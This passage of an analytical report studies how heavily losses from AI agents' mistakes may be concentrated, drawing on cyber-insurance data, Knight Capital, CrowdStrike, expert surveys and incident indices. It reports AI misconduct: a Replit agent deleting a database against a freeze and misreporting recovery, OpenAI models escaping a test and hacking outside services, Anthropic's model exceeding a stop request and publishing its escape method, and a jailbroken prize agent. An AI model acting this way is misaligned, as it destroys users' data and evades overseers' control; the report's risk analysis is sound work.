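These three figures give a rough check on the distribution's shape. In a Pareto distribution, α is the same between any two points. Here it is about 0.67 between the median and the top 10%, and 0.82 between the top 10% and the top 2.5%, so the tail gets somewhat thinner as losses grow. Fitted to the first two figures, a lognormal distribution would put the threshold for the top 2.5% at $3.3 million, and a Pareto distribution would put it at $7.3 million. The actual threshold, $5 million, is between the two. The largest losses may be greater than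 recorded, because insurers count only what a policy covers, up to its maximum.

From 2019 to 2024, the median loss rose by about 80%, while consumer prices rose by 23%. The threshold for the top 10% of losses grew by a factor of 2.4, and the threshold for the top 2.5% grew by a factor of 2.1. Losses of every size therefore grew by roughly similar factors, and α between the top two thresholds rose slightly, from about 0.80 to 0.87. Very large losses still became more common. If α was about 0.8 in 2019, roughly 1.4% of that year's losses exceeded $5.1 million, compared with 2.5% in 2024.

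Over a longer period, the ratio of extreme to median losses seems to have fallen. Cyentia reports that extreme losses grew fivefold to $32 million, while the median grew 15-fold.

Henderson and colleagues studied incidents that hit several organizations at once, which makes their work the most relevant to correlated failures. They used an AI model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They measured each event's size by the number of organizations that filed claims, adjusted for the number of claims available each year. The tail index was 0.74, so an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. A lognormal distribution fitted slightly better than a power law, but not significantly so. The number of victims is only a rough guide to cost. The four events known to have cost about $1 billion or more were all among the ten with the most victims, but one ranked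 seventh.

The same study estimates how often an event 100 times larger than the largest in its data would occur. Henderson and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times, fitted a power law each time, and averaged the waiting times. They estimate that such an event, a loss of about $200 billion, would occur once in 206 years. They consider this manageable because two natural disasters in the past 20 years have cost more.

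The estimate is less certain than it seems, because the waiting times have a standard deviation of 621 years and a few fits with thin tails and extremely long waits can raise the average. The study also estimates that an event as large as the largest in its data occurs about every 4.2 years. With an α of 0.74, that implies a wait of about 127 years for an event 100 times larger.

### Operational losses at banks

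Operational losses are banks' losses from fraud, errors, failed systems and similar causes. *The modelling of operational risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) analyzed more than 47,000 of them from 89 banks, which the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, had gathered in a survey launched in 2002. For each of eight business lines, Moscadelli pooled the banks' losses and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for losses above a high threshold. The model fit the largest losses well.

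The eight tail indices ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, although Chen and Wang note that only two were significantly so at the 95% level. For the other four, the data were compatible with a finite mean. *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examines what such heavy tails imply for managing risk, including whether a bank can still count on losses in different lines of business to balance out.

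A decade later, in *Discussion on the paper "Evidence, Estimates and Extreme Values from Austria"* (2014), Moscadelli commented on a study of more than 42,000 losses and pointed out two problems with this kind of analysis. First, estimates from the generalized Pareto distribution can become unstable when the analyst moves the threshold. Second, banks often put losses that affect the whole organization in an "other" category, so leaving that category out may remove the most severe cases.

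Chen and Wang also list tail indices of 1 or below for cost overruns in IT projects and about 0.65 for the size of detected corporate fraud. They collected these examples to show that infinite-mean models are useful in practice, so the list isn't a representative sample of business losses.

### Why the tails may be so heavy

Maillart and Sornette offer an explanation based on the size of organizations. Among 269 universities and 105 companies, the largest breaches grew faster than the number of employees, roughly as *S*^1.3 for an organization with *S* employees. Large organizations are also rare. The share with more than *S* employees falls roughly as 1/*S*, a pattern called Zipf's law. A breach of *V* records can therefore happen only at organizations with at least about *V*^(1/1.3) employees, leaving out a constant factor, and their share is proportional to

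1/*V*^(1/1.3) ≈ *V*^−0.77

If an intruder who gets in is about as likely to take many records as few, breaches as a whole will have an α of about 0.77. This is within the margin of error of the 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette measured.

Insurance claims fit this explanation. In Verizon's data, the median loss at companies with revenue above $250 million was more than seven times the median at companies with revenue below $25 million. The threshold for the top 2.5% of losses was 22 times higher.

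Agents' losses could have a heavy tail for the same reason. Suppose the share of agents able to lose more than *R* dollars falls as *R*^−μ, all agents misbehave equally often, and a misbehavior typically costs a fixed fraction of the most that agent can lose. Losses across all agents then have a tail index of μ, even though each agent's losses are capped. The heaviness of the tail would depend on how unequally owners hand out authority, so researchers could estimate μ by surveying permissions before any large loss happens.

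### Knight Capital, 2012

Two failures of ordinary software show what limits a loss when an automated system has wide authority. On August 1, 2012, the American stock-trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading. According to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had copied new code to seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the last one. On that server, customer orders triggered an old function that kept sending orders to the market even after the customer orders had been filled.

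The system made more than four million trades while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy, and owed about $3.15 billion of stocks it had sold without owning. Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to any control that could block orders. The loss therefore depended on how long the staff took to stop the system and how much of the money Knight could recover. The positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute for 45 minutes. Because shares can be resold, Knight lost only about 7% of the positions' value. If the system had been sending irreversible payments at the same rate, Knight could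 have lost more than $6 billion, assuming it had that much to send.

Taleb and Cirillo point out that a firm's own operational losses can't exceed what the firm is worth. Knight's losses came close enough to that limit that it needed $400 million from outside investors within days. The limit doesn't apply to losses that fall on a firm's customers.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike's security software has deep access to its customers' computers, and the company can update it remotely. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

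Delta Air Lines, which canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, told investors in August 2024 that it had lost $380 million in revenue and incurred $170 million in additional costs. For the total loss across all companies, Henderson and colleagues use a figure of $1.7 billion from a catalog of cyber catastrophes. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 alone, excluding Microsoft. Delta's figures add up to about a third of the $1.7 billion estimate, which suggests that this estimate may be too low.

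According to its own review, CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had been switched off or offline, but many of those that had already crashed needed somebody to restart them by hand, so the supply of technicians limited how quickly they recovered. The loss was also smaller because the update stopped computers from starting but left their data intact. If it had erased their disks, the affected machines would have been far more expensive to restore, even with the same 78-minute withdrawal.

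### Do these tails apply to AI agents?

Several causes of heavy tails in the older records also apply to agents. Companies differ enormously in how much their agents can access. An agent with access to a whole database can delete all of it about as easily as one table. Many agents also share a model or a tool, as many companies shared CrowdStrike's software. Leach (2022) found that cyber incidents in the United States cost more when they affected several organizations at once.

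Verizon's category of software supply-chain incidents, which includes outages caused by bugs in critical software, may be the closest match to mistakes by an agent that can deploy code. Only 2% of claims fall into this category, but their median loss is about $253,000 and the top 2.5% exceed $100 million, about 400 times the median. For all claims, the same ratio is about 60. The comparison is rough, because the top 2.5% of such a small category may be only a dozen or two claims, and policy limits cap the recorded amounts.

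A hacker looks for the most valuable data, whereas an agent that misreads an invoice isn't trying to cause the largest possible loss. Accidents can still be costly, though. Leach found that malicious incidents tended to cost less than accidental ones, except in the upper tail. In the data that Edwards and colleagues studied, accidental exposures were nearly twice as common as malicious breaches, and their sizes were skewed further toward large ones. If the pattern holds for agents, attackers who manipulate them would matter mainly for the most extreme losses.

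People can also limit an agent's losses in ways that are hard to apply to a hacker. An owner can set a maximum payment, and a provider can shut down a faulty model everywhere at once. Organizations also adapt during an emergency. Henderson and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. Companies that heard about the attack switched off their computers before it reached them. Such reactions make extreme losses less likely, but only if people notice the problem in time. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

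A tail estimated from past losses may also become inaccurate if the conditions that produced them change. Maillart and Sornette found a stable distribution over eight years, even as the number of breaches rose sharply, which is some reason to trust estimates from older data. Agents' authority seems to be changing much faster, judging by Stein's download figures, so an α fitted to agents' losses in one year might be wrong the next.

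We can therefore reasonably expect a few incidents to account for much of the harm agents do, but we can't assume that agents share the tail index of 0.7 found for data breaches. Nobody seems to have published a severity distribution fitted to financial losses from agents' mistakes. *ERRORQUAKE* comes closest, but it covers only errors in text.

### What 272 experts expect

Without loss data, researchers can ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Participants in a Delphi survey answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths, more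 than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization.

The table gives the average estimates for the five risks the experts rated most severe, assuming that governments and organizations take no additional measures against AI risks.

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
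| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had an average of at least 10%. Under the assumption that governments and organizations instead made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks each fell to 12%. All 24 risks stayed at or above 5%.

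The intervals measure uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range of the experts' opinions. Saeri and colleagues describe the estimates as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They also warn against combining the 18 probabilities into a chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

The numbers are harder to interpret because the definition of catastrophe includes both a million deaths and $100 billion in losses. That works out to $100,000 per death, whereas US regulators typically value preventing a death at over $10 million. An expert thinking of financial losses was therefore judging a much less extreme event than one thinking of deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

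Few of the estimates are about agents' mistakes. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers deliberate use by people, and power centralization could occur even if every AI system worked as intended. The dangerous capabilities category includes accidents but combines them with misuse and misaligned aims. A separate category for AI misalignment is closer to the subject. Its average estimate fell by about eight percentage points, to 9%, when the experts assumed practical countermeasures.

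The experts' estimates are also much higher than an extrapolation from past cyber losses. Henderson and colleagues estimate that a $200 billion event happens once in 206 years, which implies about a 2.4% chance in any five-year period. The experts' 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is almost nine times as high, although it covers more kinds of harm and has a lower financial threshold. The extrapolation may be too low because past losses can't reflect attacks that only newer AI systems make possible. The experts' estimates may also be too high, and Saeri and colleagues note that some biases could have inflated them.

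## What harm have AI agents' mistakes done so far?

Public records of AI agents' mistakes include deleted databases, misdirected payments and break-ins at other companies, but few include a cost. Among the cases below, the largest reported loss from an agent in ordinary use is $250,000, though the evidence for it is weak. The most expensive case happened at an AI company, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test.

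### Deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a network for software companies, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. Despite instructions to freeze all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. According to AgentRisk (2026), a small public catalog of agent failures, it also made up about 4,000 user records, gave misleading reports of what it had done, and told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the database wouldn't work. Lemkin tried anyway and restored the database.

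The agent could delete the database because Replit had given it direct access, with only an instruction as a safeguard. The loss stayed small because an earlier version survived. AgentRisk lists the financial loss as zero, which excludes the time Lemkin spent on the repair. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false claim about the earlier version, that claim would have done more lasting damage than the deletion.

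The agent later said it had panicked, but a language model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence about the cause. Replit focused its response on permissions. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The nine-second deletion that Jarmak cites happened at the company PocketOS in April 2026. The agent could delete the backups too, so the company couldn't count on the kind of recovery that Lemkin had.

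A similar story from Swedish television turned out to be wrong. On October 14, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a report by the newspaper *Aftonbladet* about the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Unnamed sources had told the newspaper that the production company gave an AI agent access to its server and the agent deleted a finished season and many hundreds of days of work. Örn's headline presented the agent's role as fact, although the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed on the same day.

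Five days later Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the season had to be edited again, and TV4 moved the premiere from November to 2027. TV4 investigated itself, but a named broadcaster's finding is better evidence than a claim from unnamed sources. A list of agent failures compiled from the first day's headlines would have included this case. Without a working backup, a deletion does the same damage whether a person or an agent makes it.

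### Misdirected money

AgentRisk also reports that on February 14, 2026, an agent misread an amount and sent $250,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet instead of $4. The wallet had no limit on single payments or daily totals, and nobody had to confirm large transfers. Once the agent sent the money, the owner could not reverse the payment. If an agent made this mistake once in every 62,500 payments of $4, it would lose as much as it paid out correctly.

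The entry cites no report of the event itself, only the front page of an incident database and a general security guide. It doesn't identify the transaction either, although cryptocurrency transfers usually leave a public record. Using this figure as evidence would be unwise until someone traces it to the wallet's owner or to the transfer.

A smaller loss is better documented. In November 2024 the makers of a game called Freysa put an agent in charge of a prize pool and told it never to release the money. Players paid between $10 and $4,500 per message to try to change its mind. The agent refused 481 times, then transferred the whole pool of $47,316 to the player who made the 482nd attempt.

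The player caused this loss on purpose, since winning was the point of the game, but it is a clear example of a low failure rate combined with high severity. The agent refused 99.8% of the attempts but still lost the whole pool, which was the most it could lose, because the rule against paying was only an instruction and no software enforced it.

### Models that broke out of tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four services that OpenAI did not name. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that agents had been cooperating for months beforehand, apparently without OpenAI's knowledge.

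Nobody had given the models permission to enter these systems, so an auditor who used their permissions to estimate the possible damage would have put it far too low. Limits on an agent cap the possible loss only as long as the agent can't get around them.

Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time and any damage to Hugging Face and the other services. When OpenAI announced its response on August 18, it had not yet published a full technical account, and the public didn't know what the company had asked the models to do.

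OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, its first such pause over safety, and kept its largest planned runs on hold after that. Its new safeguards increase the computing needed for parts of its training by about 20%. But the company told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It had separately concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause at that level. The losses from the pause therefore can't all be attributed to the July incident.

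Under the new rules, automated monitors must raise an alert about worrying activity within 30 minutes. Staff must then stop the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This one-hour limit is a great improvement on months, but it is far too long to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for reporting safety problems inside the company (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It then paused training a second time after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and explained that a research model had gained limited internet access. The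 company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

Other developers had similar incidents. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the model's test incorrectly. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website, reports the disclosure and also mentions an incident at Anthropic.

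The companies were looking harder for incidents, and a new internal reporting process raises the number recorded even if the models behave exactly as before. The large number of disclosures within three months therefore does not necessarily mean that models were quickly becoming harder to contain, though they may well have been.

### How much would severity have to rise?

These cases are too few to show a trend. Seeing one takes aggregate data, such as Trout and colleagues' index, in which incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025.

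The incident side of the index is the average of four series, each divided by its 2023 level where the data allow. One counts generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on press coverage and volunteers. Another counts lawsuits. The other two combine safety figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, such as complaints about content, banned accounts and reports of child sexual abuse material.

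The usage side averages five series: ChatGPT users, Gemini users, messages sent to ChatGPT, text processed by models, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts double because the other four mostly reflect consumers.

By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times, so incidents per use had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level (3.77/19.26). The mean loss per incident would have to rise by a factor of about 5.1 (1/0.196) to cancel that improvement. The average loss per use would then be the same as in 2023, and total losses would have grown 19-fold along with usage.

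A fivefold rise in two years would be very fast for ordinary losses. In Verizon's insurance claims, the median cyber loss took five years to rise by 80%. But a single event can greatly change the mean. If 1,000 incidents cost an average of $1,000 each, one more costing $4.1 million would raise the mean about fivefold without changing the median.

The break-even factor also depends heavily on which data go into the index. Trout and colleagues recalculated it leaving out one series at a time, and also compared some individual series directly. Dividing 1 by each of their ratios gives the rise in mean severity that would cancel the fall:

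| Comparison | Incidents per use, relative to the start | Rise in mean severity that cancels the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Full index, 2023–2025 | 19.6% | 5.1-fold |
| Without ChatGPT's user numbers | 11.2% | 8.9-fold |
| Without the AI Incident Database | 30.9% | 3.2-fold |
| AI Incident Database against business spending | 8.7% | 11.5-fold |
| Lawsuits against business spending | 12.1% | 8.3-fold |
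| OpenAI's content figures against ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 87.5% | 1.1-fold |

The last comparison is the only one that takes both numbers from the same company, and it covers just one year. OpenAI's content figures grew 5.1-fold that year while messages grew 5.8-fold, so the figure per message fell. A 14% rise in mean severity would have cancelled that improvement. Trout and colleagues suspect that OpenAI got better at detecting violations, which would mean the true rate fell further.

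### What the index leaves out

The finding that incidents per use fell is fairly robust. Trout and colleagues tried 45 versions of the index with one or two series missing, and incidents per use fell clearly in 44 of them. The exception omits both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only company figures. In that version incidents grew almost 146-fold, which they attribute mainly to missing data for 2023. For example, Anthropic has no figure for banned accounts in 2023 and reported no child abuse material that year, so neither series has a usable starting point.

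The index's main weakness is that it doesn't isolate agents. Most of its incidents come from consumers, and many are deliberate misuse. A banned account may represent harm that the company prevented. The lawsuits include copyright disputes, which don't involve agents' mistakes. The usage data has the same problem, since none of the five series counts agents' actions. The 80% fall is therefore not an estimate of the fall in agents' misbehavior per action.

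It also makes "mean severity" hard to define. The index counts both a banned account and a lawsuit over a death, and no common unit measures both. The fivefold break-even is useful for judging how large a change in severity would matter, but nobody could check it against the index's data.

Several of the biases work in opposite directions. As AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering its smaller failures, which would make the incident count grow too slowly. Trout and colleagues think this outweighs the effect of growing public interest in AI. Better detection at the AI companies makes the count grow too fast. Newer models often process a lot of text before they answer, so incidents per unit of text can fall even if answers are no safer. Falling prices can raise the number of incidents per dollar spent, because a dollar buys more use than it did in 2023.

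Even a real fall in incidents per use may overstate how much the models have improved. Trout and colleagues point out that users have also learned where AI works reliably. If people have stopped using chatbots for tasks that often went wrong, incidents per use will fall even if the model hasn't changed.

Lawsuit counts are an imperfect measure of harm. After removing duplicates and cases about other technology, Trout and colleagues counted 173 suits from the three years, but elsewhere they cite a count of about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025 alone, 140% more than in 2024. A suit is also only an allegation, and courts may take years to decide whether the harm was real.

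### Severity ratings

Unlike the index, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates how serious each incident was. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates the severity of several kinds of harm. MIT found that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT cautions that people submit reports voluntarily, so the incidents are not a representative sample.

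*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzes a June 2026 copy of the tracker, which contains 1,498 incidents. Malicious actors account for 567 of them. Only 314, about a fifth, belong to the category closest to agents' mistakes, which covers safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems. Each incident has ratings for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harm, with separate scores for direct, indirect and inferred effects.

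MIT highlights a rise in the severity of toxic and malicious content, based on a seven-year fall in the share of incidents rated "negligible" for it. That may be a real deterioration, but it concerns what AI systems produce and what people do with it, not an agent's power to spend money or delete data. MIT also found that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell from 2021 to 2025, while the shares involving fraud and deliberate harm grew. Because the total number of incidents also grew, failures of capability or robustness may not have become rarer.

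Giudici and colleagues measured how unevenly severity is spread over incidents. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated. A kind of harm can look concentrated merely because most incidents don't involve it, so this may not be evidence of a heavy tail. For example, MIT found only one incident whose direct environmental damage was worse than negligible.

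The ratings also can't show whether mean severity has risen fivefold, because they only rank harms. A severe financial loss ranks above a moderate one, but it could be three times as large or 3,000 times as large. Giudici and colleagues chose a method for ranked data because incident databases often have no reliable figures for severity, or none at all.

### Is severity rising?

Trout and colleagues claim that the worst losses are growing. Their earliest case is from 2022, when Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount that the airline had to honor. In 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. More lawsuits over deaths followed in 2026, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

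More incidents tend to produce a larger worst loss, but the number of incidents alone can hardly explain a jump from a discount to tens of millions of dollars. Even at an α of 0.7, the growth in the incident index would make the typical worst loss only 6.7 times larger. The cases chosen are hard to compare, because the list mixes a sum that an airline had to pay with sums that plaintiffs claim or might settle for. The Air Canada case was famous, but the list also doesn't establish that it was the worst of its year.

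These systems could only write, so if the Wolf River claim is true, an AI system that couldn't act caused a far larger loss than any deployed agent in the cases above. Trout and colleagues also mention Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find unknown security flaws in every major operating system. That ability is a good reason to expect larger losses in the future, but it doesn't count as harm done so far.

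Selective reporting could produce both trends in this debate. Suppose AI causes 900 losses of $100 and 100 losses of $10,000 every year. At first the press reports all of them, so the record shows 1,000 incidents a year with a mean loss of $1,090. Later it reports only one in ten of the small losses, so the record shows 190 incidents a year with a mean loss of about $5,310. Recorded incidents have fallen by 81% and their mean severity has risen almost fivefold, although the AI systems and the harm they do have not changed.

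Nobody knows how much harm agents' mistakes have done, but incident lists clearly depend on who reports. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalog of cases where agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, had 44 entries. Of these, 21 came from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. The compilers chose another 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating in their own tests. Companies supplied the remaining two anonymously.

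The compilers warn that there may be much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch, so the incident counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. The compilers' scores also measure how far an agent overstepped and how well it hid this, not how much damage the action did.

Loss figures are often missing or hard to interpret. AgentRisk rates 14 of its 18 incidents "critical", but lists a financial loss of zero for three of those 14. The three are the Replit deletion, a security hole that could have let outsiders take over hundreds of agents, and a flaw that researchers demonstrated in a tool for coding agents. A zero can therefore mean that the owner recovered the data, that nobody estimated the cost, or that the harm was only possible. Averaging such entries would not give a meaningful measure of severity.

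Companies also have good reason not to disclose embarrassing failures, especially when no customer has noticed. A business that loses $2 million to its own purchasing agent may tell only its insurer. The public record therefore doesn't show whether agents' mistakes are becoming more harmful. Stein's download figures suggest that agents are gaining tools that change things, which is still the stronger reason to expect more severe mistakes.

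### Compared with older software failures

The known accidental losses from agents are small compared with those from major failures of ordinary software. Knight Capital's faulty trading cost more than $460 million, over 1,800 times the reported cryptocurrency transfer and at least 30 times the estimated computing bill for OpenAI's investigation. The CrowdStrike outage cost billions of dollars, or tens of billions in the United States alone according to the estimate that Trout and colleagues use.

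Much of the gap is due to differences in authority, since the Replit agent had access to only one database and the agent in the cryptocurrency case to only one wallet. The OpenAI models reached further, but the cost to the companies they hacked is unknown, so the true gap may be smaller than it appears from these figures.

No agent has yet caused a loss as large as Knight's $460 million, which is also unsurprising. If agents' losses had the tail index of 0.7 found for data breaches, only about one in 190 losses above $250,000 would exceed $460 million. With a tail index of 1.2, only about one in 8,300 would. Hardly any agent losses of even $250,000 are on public record, so we can't infer from the absence of a much larger one which tail index is closer to the truth.

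## Do models that misbehave less often also do less harm?

AI developers see many failures that never become public, because they test their models before release and monitor how their own staff use them. Some of their records cover how serious a misbehavior was as well as how often it happened. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that one of its models was both the best behaved it had released and probably the riskiest.

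### Claude Mythos Preview

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned to date "by a significant margin", but said that it probably posed more alignment-related risk than any model before it. Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more cautious than a less skilled guide but leads harder climbs, where the added danger can more than outweigh the caution.

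A more capable model can do more damage when it pursues a bad goal or misunderstands a request, and Mythos Preview is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It also tends to solve problems in ways that an average user wouldn't think of, so people supervising it casually catch less. Because it usually works well, people let it work alone for longer and with more access. The owner decides how much access to give, as in the *b*/*r* model, but greater skill and unfamiliar methods would raise severity even if the owner never changed a permission.

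Anthropic's staff gave the model more access than its predecessors and checked on it less often. They then recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs anyone at the company was running, despite warnings to be careful. In another, a tester told it to break out of a secured computer and send a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being told to.

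Nearly all the incidents, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Those versions took unwanted actions less often than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, but their worst failures were more serious. The claim about severity is based on Anthropic's judgment, since it published no estimate of the damage. The known harm was modest, mainly interrupted work and leaked technical details. Heavier use could explain part of the change, because the worst failure tends to be more serious when a model takes more actions, even if failures are no more severe on average.

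Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating covers the risk that a model uses its access inside an organization to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. That is a narrower danger than the system card's incidents, and it excludes unintentional mistakes such as misreading an invoice.

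Anthropic estimated separately how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to get past the company's safeguards. A more capable model can make fewer harmful attempts but be more likely to succeed at each one. If attempts become half as likely but three times as likely to succeed, the risk rises by 50%. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic said limited access alone wasn't enough to rule out any of the dangers it considered.

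### Tests of destructive actions

After the incidents, Anthropic built a test of recklessness. The tested model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, under time pressure and with nobody to ask. A second AI model simulates the results of the tested model's commands, so nothing real can break. The tested model fails if it does something destructive or gives up without looking for a safe way to finish.

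*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card's findings, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These rates include giving up too easily as well as taking destructive actions, so they are not rates of destructive actions alone. Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3% of the time and gave up too easily the other 0.5%.

Anthropic's description of the test omits the number of trials, which matters for percentages this small. The results would fit 380 trials with one destructive action and two cases of giving up. In that case, the true rate of destructive actions could be from less than 0.01% to about 1.5%. With 10,000 trials, the range would be about 0.2% to 0.4%.

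In a second test, Anthropic collected sessions of real coding work in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. It cut each session off just before the destructive step, had both models choose the next action, and used another AI model to judge the result. Mythos Preview chose a destructive action in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. The percentages are high because the test used only situations in which a model had already gone wrong, so they don't measure rates in ordinary use.

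Failures fell about tenfold between the two models on the simulated task, but only by about half in the real sessions. The tests count different things, and Anthropic warns that the size of the drop in real sessions depends heavily on which model's sessions it used. The difference still matters for expected loss, because average severity would only have to double to cancel the improvement in real sessions, but would have to rise tenfold to cancel the one on the simulated task.

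### OpenAI's severity levels

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models three months later, and the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse than its predecessor at staying within users' instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) grades misaligned behavior by coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behavior that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Level 4 is behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

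Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, in a simulation and in real use by OpenAI's staff, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI has never seen Sol take a level 4 action. In one level 3 case, a user authorized Sol to delete three remote machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, killed the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

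OpenAI suspects persistence is part of the cause. At its highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI's staff use widely, Sol keeps pursuing a goal for longer than GPT-5.5 did. That is useful for fixing a difficult bug but harmful when a security rule is in the way.

Some lesser faults became rarer at the same time. OpenAI predicted that in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Sol would be about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent whether it had completed its work. This prediction and the level 3 results come from different kinds of use, so they can't be added together. An invented example shows how such a pattern could increase harm within one job. Suppose that in 10,000 tasks, an agent's mild misbehaviors, at $10 each, fall from 100 to 70, while its serious ones, at $10,000 each, rise from one to two. The total number of misbehaviors falls from 101 to 72, but the expected loss rises from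 $11,000 to $20,700.

### Replaying old conversations

Before releasing a model, OpenAI predicts how often it will misbehave, using a method it calls deployment simulation. For ChatGPT, it samples past conversations from users who allow this, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. An automated system then labels the new replies. The share labeled deceptive, for example, is the new model's predicted rate of deception.

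To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own past conversations and compared the new replies with the originals. The median error was a factor of 1.5 for misaligned behavior and 1.2 for content that breaks OpenAI's rules. With an error of 1.5, a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be estimated at about 7 or 15. This check tests whether replay reproduces a known model's behavior, which is easier than forecasting a new model's. OpenAI couldn't properly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much.

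Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools, giving it access to the code as it stood at the time and to records of how the tools had responded. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the replayed one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect.

Rare behavior is the main weakness. If the real and replayed samples each contain *k* examples of some behavior, OpenAI's formula for random noise implies that chance alone will often make the two rates differ by a factor of up to about

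e^(1.645 × √(2/*k*))

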